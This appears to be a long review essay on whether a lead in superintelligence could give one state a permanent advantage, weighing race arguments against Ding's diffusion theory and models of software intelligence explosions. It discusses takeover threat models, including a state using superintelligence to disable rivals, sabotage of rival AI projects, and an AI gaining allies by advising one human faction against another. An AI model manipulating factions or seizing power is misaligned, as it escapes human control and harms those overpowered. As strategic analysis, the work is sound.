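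Whether the leader can keep its lead depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each project discovers everything for itself, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

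Kokotajlo concluded that progress spread across many projects makes a decisive advantage unlikely. When a commenter asked whether the lead in ideas might be what matters for taking over the world, Kokotajlo allowed that it might. If so, a leader could gain power over a rival even as its lead in time shrank. He still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain the advantage. He quotes Christiano, who finds it plausible that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could.

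The second premise therefore depends on the first more than it seems to. A lab with a vast automated workforce might keep its lead, because it would find more of its own ideas and rely less on public ones. Without that workforce, a lab that had the best model in a busy worldwide industry would probably see its lead shrink.

### Secrecy and theft

Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that the third premise was false, and would stay false until the United States changed course. He wrote that American labs had such poor security that China could easily steal their most important algorithms. It might even steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an automated AI researcher. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, and might get through it faster by taking less care.

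Aschenbrenner also did not expect a shortage of hardware to hold China back for long. He thought China could make good enough chips, and in the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the entire United States has. He valued America's lead in algorithms most, and expected it to be as useful within a few years as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. That lead lasts only if labs can keep their algorithms secret, so he treats the premise partly as a demand that the government make it true.

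### From capability to military power

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage as the coalition had.

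The arithmetic is correct, but it does not make a lead of months decisive. At ten times the normal pace, three months equals two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies often fight enemies whose equipment is that much newer. For three months to equal 25 years, progress would have to run at 100 times the normal pace. Aschenbrenner limits his claim about months to a rapid intelligence explosion. He also suggests that the first superintelligences might be decisive by themselves, before anyone deploys them widely, for instance by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking. The Gulf War does not support this suggestion, because the coalition won with weapons it had already bought in quantity and trained its troops to use. Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against a nuclear-armed rival, which is a much harder case than Iraq.

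Hendrycks and colleagues use an older example, comparing a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Members of Grace's reading group had argued over the same example. A few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire of millions, and then did it again in Peru, but epidemics and local allies helped them greatly. Kokotajlo answered in that thread that an AI might find allies too, by advising one human faction against another. The example shows that a small force with better technology can win, but not how much the technology contributed.

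### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country could become dominant without fighting. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks that if AI could do all mental and physical work, the larger economy would grow faster and widen its lead. A country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce more output to spend.

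Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1 and k is 0.02, they initially grow at 4% and 2% a year. After 20 years their sizes are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger is six times the size of the smaller, up from twice. After 24 years it is 26 times as large. In year 25 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

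Trade among the other countries makes it harder for the leader to win, because they then grow as one large economy, and a country with 25% of world output loses to a bloc with 75%. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above that level. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

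No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in several countries. Cutting off trade might reduce every country's output to a third for a while. Davidson thinks the leading state might accept this, because an economy that doubles every year, or eventually every few weeks, would soon make up the loss.

Davidson takes copying, which he calls technological diffusion, much more seriously. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. A German manufacturer might hire an American superintelligence to tell its workers how to build robots in its existing factories. Germany would then have those robots and the next generation they built. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban its own companies from making profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably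 outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. He can imagine a bloc of democracies doing this against authoritarian states, or a small group that had seized power doing it against everyone. He calls the whole analysis speculative and says he is most uncertain about this part.

One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is that Davidson gives copying too much weight. When AIs do all the research, no human will know the important secrets or be able to leak them, and spies won't be able to join the staff. A lab deep into an intelligence explosion would also be very hard to hack. But its weights would be more valuable to steal, since a thief would get the entire research team. This reply also has little bearing on Davidson's example of the German factory, where the American company sells its help openly.

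### Making the lead permanent

Davidson points out that a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would then catch up. He thinks the country could keep its lead by claiming resources in space before that happened. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would stay dominant even after its rivals had matched its technology. It is less clear that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of those resources, and he does not try to settle the point.

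In the view Amadori and colleagues describe, the leading state could also force every other country to stop its AI programme, by threats or by attack. The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Aschenbrenner hopes for a deal instead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could promise China and others not to interfere in their affairs, and share the benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on who may build such systems. He fears that a dictator in the same position, with a robot army and police programmed to obey, would no longer have to worry about the coups and uprisings that have helped to end past dictatorships.

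The nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly, which the United States did not make permanent. It proposed international control of atomic weapons under the Baruch Plan, but the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western powers could outvote him. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's explanation for such restraint, which is that people are reluctant to stake everything they have on a 50-50 chance of doubling it. An artificial system might not share that reluctance. The United States also may not have been able to dominate the world if it had tried. One member of the reading group noted that the Soviet Union had recently lost much of its territory and most of its industry to Germany, and had recovered.

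### What presidents and company heads say

Public figures who talk about winning rarely commit to all five premises. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August for actions to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In these remarks, neither man explains why the winner would stay ahead for good. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) repeats Trump's pledge that America will win the race. Its title comes from Kenneth Pomeranz's history of how Europe pulled ahead of China economically, a divergence that took generations and that China has since partly reversed.

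Some of the clearest corporate claims that a lead could last come from Anthropic. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors, reported in the press in 2023, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". They also quote essays from 2024 and 2025 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage" and imagined an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. In its 2026 policy paper, Anthropic is more cautious and rejects the idea of a finish line.

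### Accepting the premises without racing

A government that believes all five premises should expect its rival to believe them too. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* considers a case where the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as bombing American data centres.

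Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on this problem. They accept that an intelligence recursion could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, and that even a recursion that didn't become an explosion might leave the leader ahead for years or indefinitely. But they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. A rival's survival would be at risk if the leading state lost control of its AI, and the rival would be at that state's mercy if it kept control, so the rival has reason to wreck the project before it succeeds.

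Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage. It could then sabotage training in secret, for instance by having an insider tamper with the data, and escalate to overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power. As a last resort it could use missiles. The leader could put its data centres underground, but building them there might take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues think each side's fear of sabotage could hold both back without a treaty, though they recommend inspections, and data centres far from cities, to keep the standoff stable. Meanwhile, they want states to compete by adopting AI widely in their economies and armed forces, which is close to Ding's advice.

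The proposal depends on a rival noticing the danger in time and being willing to act. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. Governments may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. A faster explosion would give the rival more reason for sabotage, but if it took only months, the rival would have little time to detect it, decide what to do and act.

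Aschenbrenner thinks restraint would break down, because each side would be too tempted to dash for superintelligence and too afraid that the other would. He wants a long American lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its AI and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *The Leopold Model* that this path "too frequently dooms humanity". He traces much of the disagreement to Aschenbrenner's greater optimism about making superintelligence do what its builders intend.

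Kokotajlo now works on slowing the race down. He runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and told Lawfare about its "AI 2040" plan. Under the plan, the United States and China would delay superintelligence and open their AI research to each other enough that neither would need to race.

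## How diffusion theory is used against the race argument, and what it assumes

Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) reports that Ding's book has drawn attention from AI companies such as Microsoft and from politicians such as Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister. Several other writers now make similar arguments against treating AI as a race, and some go further than Ding.

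### The United States, China and the average engineer

The book's seventh chapter applies the theory to the United States and China. Drezner, in his *Asia Policy* review, quotes its conclusion that the United States is "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". Ding's main evidence is a count of universities where at least one researcher had published in a leading AI venue in 2020 or 2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29. Ding told The New Bazaar that he set the bar low because he wanted to know how many places could train an average AI engineer.

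Ding also reports, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, that over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than twice the Chinese rate. China came 83rd on an international index of access to and use of communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. Ding told The Wire China that China ranks around the top ten in the world on measures of innovation but nearer the forties on diffusion. Most of the figures that have dates are from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are better evidence of China's general record with software than of its use of current AI. The university count also gives a small college the same weight as a huge technical university.

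Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and a fellow at the Asia Society, agrees that adoption matters most but thinks China is doing it better. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American companies are chasing AGI while Chinese companies deploy "good enough" AI on a massive scale. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has had more than 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations.

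Ding would probably give the downloads little weight. In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), he distinguished casual use from "intensive adoption" and gave the example of Chinese hospitals that announce they have integrated DeepSeek just for publicity. The robots are better evidence for Graylin, although Ding lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt. Both could be right, because a country with an enormous manufacturing sector can install half the world's new robots while many of its factories have none. Ding's sources on this point also date from 2019 and 2020.

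### What Ding says about superintelligence

*China's AI Implementation Gap* doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but Ding has discussed them when interviewers asked. He told The New Bazaar that the main objection he hears from the American national security community is that AI might improve itself very fast and produce "an army of a hundred million programmers" able to launch cyberattacks. He did not claim to have refuted this objection. He said both sides were "monkeys throwing darts at the wall" and that the debate needed more of each perspective.

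He gave a fuller answer in the Future of Life Institute's April 2025 podcast *Inside China's AI Strategy*. The host, Gus Docker, imagined an American company whose AI improves itself until it resembles a country of geniuses in a data center. Ding thought it "fairly unlikely" that a small lead would set off growth so fast that no rival could catch up. He also doubted that cyberattacks could disable a rival, because the most important systems are not connected to outside networks and attackers need people on the ground to reach them.

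But Ding's main reply was that genius had not decided the earlier contests. France produced major inventions during the first industrial revolution, and Americans went to Germany to study chemistry during the second. A data centre full of geniuses would produce new ideas, but other countries would have geniuses too, and somebody would still have to turn the ideas into things that construction firms and schools could use. Ding said the usual forecasts "stop at the genius stage", which is where his own account begins.

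Ding also expects advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, each superhuman at a narrow task, instead of one agent that can do everything. He credits the researcher Eric Drexler, who proposed that companies would build AI this way. Different countries could then lead in different services. Docker objected that chatbots already handle all sorts of tasks. Ding answered that a factory would still want a specialised system to inspect its products. He said "maybe" when Docker asked whether AI that wrote scientific papers and planned drug development would change the picture.

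He added that his view was close to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Nor does it mean predictable, as they explained in a follow-up guide later that year. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, and argue that adoption will lag behind methods, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people and institutions change slowly. They also expect people to remain in control of AI, as they have with other tools. Their position claims more than Ding's theory because it also forecasts what advanced AI will be like, and someone could accept everything Ding says about Britain, Germany and Japan but reject that forecast.

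Ding has answered the race argument briefly and tentatively, and mostly in speech. Most of the more confident rebuttals come from other people, who either extended his work or reached similar arguments independently.

### Three replies to the race argument

Critics of racing argue that AI has no finish line, that being first does not determine who wins, and that American policy pursues the wrong goal. They often make all three claims in the same article.

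In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) make the most detailed case that the AI race has no finish line. They contrast it with the space race, which a country could win by landing on the Moon, and see only a series of temporary leads in military AI. They thus reject the fifth premise of the race argument, that the leader can lock in its advantage before it fades. But they accept that a state could win permanently if it conquered its rival, destroyed the rival's ability to do AI research or threatened it into submission. They call a surprise attack of this kind a moral abomination and say it is far from what people naturally mean by winning a race, but it is very close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage. Graylin makes a similar exception when he writes that a lead in superintelligence could disappear within weeks or months unless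 the United States used the system, untested, in an all-out strike. He expects even a successful strike to bring devastating retaliation.

Much of Arbel and Tokson's case is about copying, so it is an argument against the third premise. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it had built the model, but DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson call this copying "knowledge diffusion", but Ding's evidence on machine tools and office computers can't show how quickly a rival would copy a superintelligence.

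They also question the second premise, that automated research turns a small lead into a large one. They argue that a durable lead would require exponential growth, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent it. Exponential growth is an odd threshold because, as with Davidson's two economies, the ratio between rivals widens only if growth is faster than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that the most extreme form of such growth, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. But it also describes growth that is faster than exponential without being that extreme.

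Arbel and Tokson grant that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They object that building it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. That is a reason not to race, and perhaps a better one than the argument that the race has no finish line, but it does not dispute that superintelligence could bring those advantages.

The claim that being first does not determine who wins is mainly Ding's. It contradicts the fourth premise, that capability turns quickly into military or economic power. A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School said, "Model performance and AGI are not the end game – diffusion is". The race argument needs all five premises, so this claim alone could defeat it. The historical evidence also supports this claim more directly than the others, provided that superintelligence would be like the technologies in Ding's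 cases.

The complaint about policy is an objection to the step from the facts to what a government should do, not to any of the five premises. Ding told The New Bazaar that Washington was building a "Fortress America" to stop discoveries leaking out, when it should have been training more engineers. In the piece Roggeveen quotes for the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which would require more electricity, more manufacturing and more help for companies that want to use AI. This advice makes sense if the other two claims are right, but its benefits might come too late if they are wrong. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027, and a student who began a four-year engineering degree in 2026 would not graduate until 2030.

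### Four assumptions from the historical cases

In Ding's cases, people supplied the skills, no country monopolised innovation, the gains came late and military power followed from productivity. Whether these patterns would hold under superintelligence depends on what it could do. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a "software feedback loop" through which AI improves itself. People who expect this usually expect the same systems to do most other intellectual work too.

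Superintelligence of that kind would most clearly break the first pattern. Suppose a country has 100,000 suitable engineers and a million firms, each of which needs two years of an engineer's time to adapt AI to its business. The work would take 20 years. If the country could also run a million AI engineers as good as the human ones, it would take less than two. Ding cites a Chinese ministry report that puts China's shortage of AI workers at 5 million. That shortage would matter much less if China had enough chips to run AI that could do the missing workers' jobs.

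Adoption could still be slow for other reasons, such as old machinery, regulation and settled routines, but these have little to do with how many engineers a country trains. So AI could spread slowly, as Ding expects, and his explanation of which country spreads it best could still be wrong.

Ding told The New Bazaar that working with AI agents might depend on communication, creativity or knowledge of the humanities as much as on engineering. His theory can easily accommodate this change in skills, because people would still need training. It has more trouble with a machine that already has the skills. His preference for Drexler's picture matters to this problem because somebody has to choose and connect the narrow services, whereas a general agent might do that itself.

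The second pattern is harder to break. In an interview with Kuo (2025), *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding said that in all of his cases the most advanced economies had contested the lead in foundational breakthroughs. For example, inventors in several countries produced the electric dynamo at about the same time. If one country had superintelligence six months before its rival, that would fit this history. But the history can't show whether the six months would matter, because six months with a dynamo could not have settled a rivalry between countries. A lab would break more clearly with the past if its AI made nearly all of its discoveries and the lab kept them secret.

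Ding dates modern AI to 2012, when the program AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and showed the power of deep learning. Electricity took about four decades to raise productivity across the American economy, and the same delay would put AI's main effect around 2052. Ding thinks the delay has shrunk somewhat, but he told ECIPE that he did not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI earliest. He accepts that software can spread faster than electricity did, because nobody has to build a national network of power lines first. But he also cites a 2015 OECD study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which he says found that innovations now pass more quickly between leading firms in different countries but take longer to reach the rest of each economy.

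Believers in superintelligence can answer in two ways. They can say that AI will do the work of adoption, which would shorten the delay and break the pattern. Or they can accept the delay and say that it doesn't matter. A lab could reach superintelligence while productivity statistics still looked ordinary, and if its government could use the system at once against a rival's armed forces, the contest might be over before most firms had changed anything.

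That second answer also requires a source of power other than productivity. Ding follows Paul Kennedy in holding that countries become economic leaders first and then turn this into military and political influence, as the United States did before the two world wars. Superintelligence as Aschenbrenner describes it would give a country military power directly, without economic leadership first. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. The Soviet Union roughly matched the American arsenal by the 1970s without coming close to American productivity, so even before AI, military power was less closely tied to productivity than the theory's three main cases suggest. But these weapons did not give the Soviet Union lasting dominance, and its weak economy eventually helped bring it down.

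Ding's historical work studies technologies such as the lathe and the steam engine, which couldn't do research. He had no reason to consider recursive self-improvement, and his theory doesn't cover it, so it would be unfair to say he assumed it away. That criticism is fairer when someone applies the theory to superintelligence as if the historical cases covered it. Graylin writes about both AGI and superintelligence, and predicts that competitors will replicate AGI, but he doesn't discuss what would happen if AI did the research. Ding in his interviews, and Arbel and Tokson in their article, do consider self-improvement and give reasons for doubting that it would produce a lasting lead. Their conclusions depend on how strong those reasons are, because the history of electricity can't make up for a weak one.

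### Who has to prove their case

Ding explains his disagreement with the AI labs using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the outside view and the inside view. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case itself, as lab researchers do when they extrapolate from their latest model. Ding, who says he is not a technical expert, takes the outside view.

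Ding has good reasons for wanting the other side to prove its case. People have a poor record of forecasting technology, and they like to believe that they are living at the most important moment in history. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that talk of an intelligence explosion driven by an army of programmers might not have seemed out of place at the height of the computer revolution. Yet the productivity gains from computers took years to appear, a puzzle known as Solow's paradox. Graylin adds that the loudest supporters of the race argument are AI labs and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. The commentator Stefan Bauschard also wants proof. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he accepts that the United States can't just stop developing AI while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination, and finds Amodei's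 account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

Defenders of the race argument can reply that no earlier technology did research on itself, so history offers no similar cases. But toolmakers used machine tools to build better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design computer chips. In both cases, people still decided what to try next and judged the results. AI would be new if it also took over those decisions. According to Anthropic, it had not yet done so in June 2026.

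A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of how much the record can prove. If a pattern has held in all of n cases, and nothing else is known, the chance that it holds in the next case is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For Ding's three industrial revolutions, that is 4/5. For twenty technologies that all took decades to matter, it would be 21/22, or about 95%. Even a long record therefore leaves some room for an exception. The rule also assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is what the two sides dispute. Someone who groups AI with electricity and the computer will expect a long delay, but someone who groups it with the atomic bomb will not, since the bomb affected a war within weeks of its first test. Ding rejects the comparison with the bomb because he expects AI to be embedded in many military and economic systems, with no single weapon for states to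 count.

The burden of proof also depends on what a person wants the government to do. An all-out national programme is expensive and might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, so its supporters should have to show more than that superintelligence is possible. A cheaper precaution needs less evidence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper that recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. The money would go to AI safety, better information about AI systems at home and abroad, and plans for a crisis. Ding would presumably agree with much of this, since he told the Future of Life Institute that gradual development was more likely, but that he might be wrong and people should prepare for the worst cases.

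## Whether AI research that improves itself breaks the historical pattern

The three industrial revolutions Ding studied provide no evidence of how fast AI would improve once it did the research itself. Economists have evidence from related fields, where they have long measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. Several researchers have now applied the same methods to AI software, which they define as everything other than chips that improves an AI system, such as training methods and data.

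### A growth equation for software that improves itself

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

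If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half. The third is faster still, and software in the model becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. The outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Economists express the same idea in an equation:

growth rate of A = δA^(λ−β)

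Here A is the level of the software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The constant δ sets the starting pace. The exponent λ describes the returns to research effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress, but researchers duplicate each other's work, so economists usually assume a lower value. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

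With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the software also doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies their output by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Further improvement becomes harder by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Output rises more than difficulty, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2. All the doublings together take about seven and a half years, at which point the equation gives infinite growth. With λ = 0.4, the extra researchers multiply output by only 1.32, which is less than the increase in difficulty, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

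These cases would be hard to tell apart early on. The first two doublings take 11.6 months in the accelerating case and 12.4 months in the slowing one, and nobody can measure software progress that precisely.

### How large the effect might be

Eth and Davidson divide one exponent, λ, by the other, β, to get r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the examples above, r is 1.2 and 0.8.

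Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past growth in the number of researchers with past growth in efficiency. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to between 1 and 4, because new AI systems can do new things as well as do old things more efficiently. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. Their final range therefore includes both acceleration and slowdown.

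Software could still improve dramatically even if progress eventually slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress tails off.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen after an AI company replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs thinking 30 times as fast. Their central guess for r is 1.2. They also assume that automation would initially make software progress about eight times faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. If computing power stays constant, they find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay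 on topic, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, though RAND's work on national leads also uses estimates of this kind.

The worked example uses the same r as their central guess, so it can show which assumption matters most. They estimate that three years of recent progress is worth about a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) in AI developers' effective computing power.

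| Time for ten doublings | First doubling takes 6 months | First doubling is eight times faster |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, progress accelerates | 3.7 years | 5.6 months |
| λ = 0.5, progress is steady | 5 years | 7.5 months |
| λ = 0.4, progress slows | 7 years | 10.5 months |

In every row, the tenfold doubling takes less than a year if automation starts with an eightfold jump, and years if it doesn't. Over this range, the size of the initial jump matters far more than whether r is above 1, which researchers have argued about most. The jump is also hard to estimate, and Davidson and Houlden rely on surveys of AI researchers, a list of things that automated researchers might do better, and a simple economic model.

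AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. They give 65% for better chip designs alone, 80% for robots that build more chip factories, and about 90% for all three together. These estimates exclude regulation and other human decisions to slow down. The loop they think most likely to accelerate needs robots, mines and factories, so AI would first have to spread into a good part of the physical economy, which is much closer to Ding's account than a breakthrough inside one laboratory would be.

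### The time each cycle takes

The growth equation assumes continuous improvement, as if each slightly better AI immediately began working on its successor. In practice, people or an AI must first train the successor, which takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay, which he calls the generation time, determines whether runaway growth is possible.

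Suppose each cycle of self-improvement takes three months, so a lab completes forty cycles in ten years. Forty finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is, and the same is true of the cycles completed by any other date. Capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of the cycles shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, infinitely many cycles fit into two years if the first takes one year and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before. Cycles of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so only a finite number finish by any fixed date and capability stays finite.

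In the worked example, the software would therefore have to double every three days after 60 doublings. If a training run still took a month, each run would have to deliver about ten doublings. Growth might keep speeding up this way for a while, and Ord thinks the more likely outcome is growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

He doubts that cycles can get arbitrarily short. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of training a model takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quick improvements cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out soon unless the slower parts improve too. He sketches a path in which progress speeds up as machines take over from people, settles into fast but steady exponential growth, and then levels off.

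Eth and Davidson answered part of this. If training became 30 times more efficient, a lab could make each run three times shorter and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. They think training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord accepts that cycles could become much shorter but disagrees that they could keep shrinking.

His argument makes a takeoff lasting minutes or days, which Bostrom took seriously, much harder to believe. But it barely weakens the case that several years of progress could happen in one. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues assume, could be dangerous without further acceleration.

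### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough sceptical argument. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this so unlikely on its face that its supporters need very strong evidence, and he thinks they have offered little.

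One of his examples is the human population. In 1960 a well-known model of its accelerating growth implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population in 2026 was a little over eight billion. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the same history as a precedent for acceleration, since the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Both uses are fair, because growth did accelerate for centuries and the people who extrapolated it were badly wrong.

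Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and the rest take longer to catch. Drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The semiconductor industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years from 1971 to 2014, but its research productivity fell eighteenfold, so it needed vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research.

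The growth equation already allows for this, since β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. By that measure, the chip industry has had high returns. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is about four doublings, and over the same 43 years the transistor count doubled about 21 times, which puts r at roughly 5. Davidson has estimated about 7 for computer hardware in general. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, progress would have accelerated. The drug figures make an explosion look less likely, and nobody knows whether AI research will turn out more like chips or more like drugs.

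Bottlenecks are a better argument for Thorstad. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a serious obstacle to growth through many orders of magnitude, but a tenfold speed-up is enough to fit a decade of progress into a year.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. In chess, each large increase in computing power has added a similar number of points to a program's Elo rating. Ord's account of measurement weakens this example. An Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. The same record shows steady progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other. Thorstad would have to say which scale is right for intelligence, and so would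 his opponents. Thorstad notes that transistor counts grew by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, and that hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Some defenders of the hypothesis have argued loosely. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that small differences in design ability can produce large differences in the machines people design, and compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that one case from the very start of a field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. That seems right, and the estimates of r have a milder form of the same weakness, because they come from about a decade of data and have to be extrapolated well beyond it.

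### Limits of computing power

Davidson told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that limited computing power was the strongest objection to a software explosion. A lab's AI researchers would have to share its chips for their experiments, no matter how many researchers it had. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, told the same publication that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself produce enormous progress.

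*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes that computing power accounts for two-thirds of the input to AI research and labour for one-third. Doubling labour alone would then raise the total input by only 26%, and a millionfold increase would raise it a hundredfold. Under this assumption, the returns to AI labour fall to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which brings r below 1.

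Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Labs can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with time to spare could check each experiment for bugs and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts and tools for existing models.

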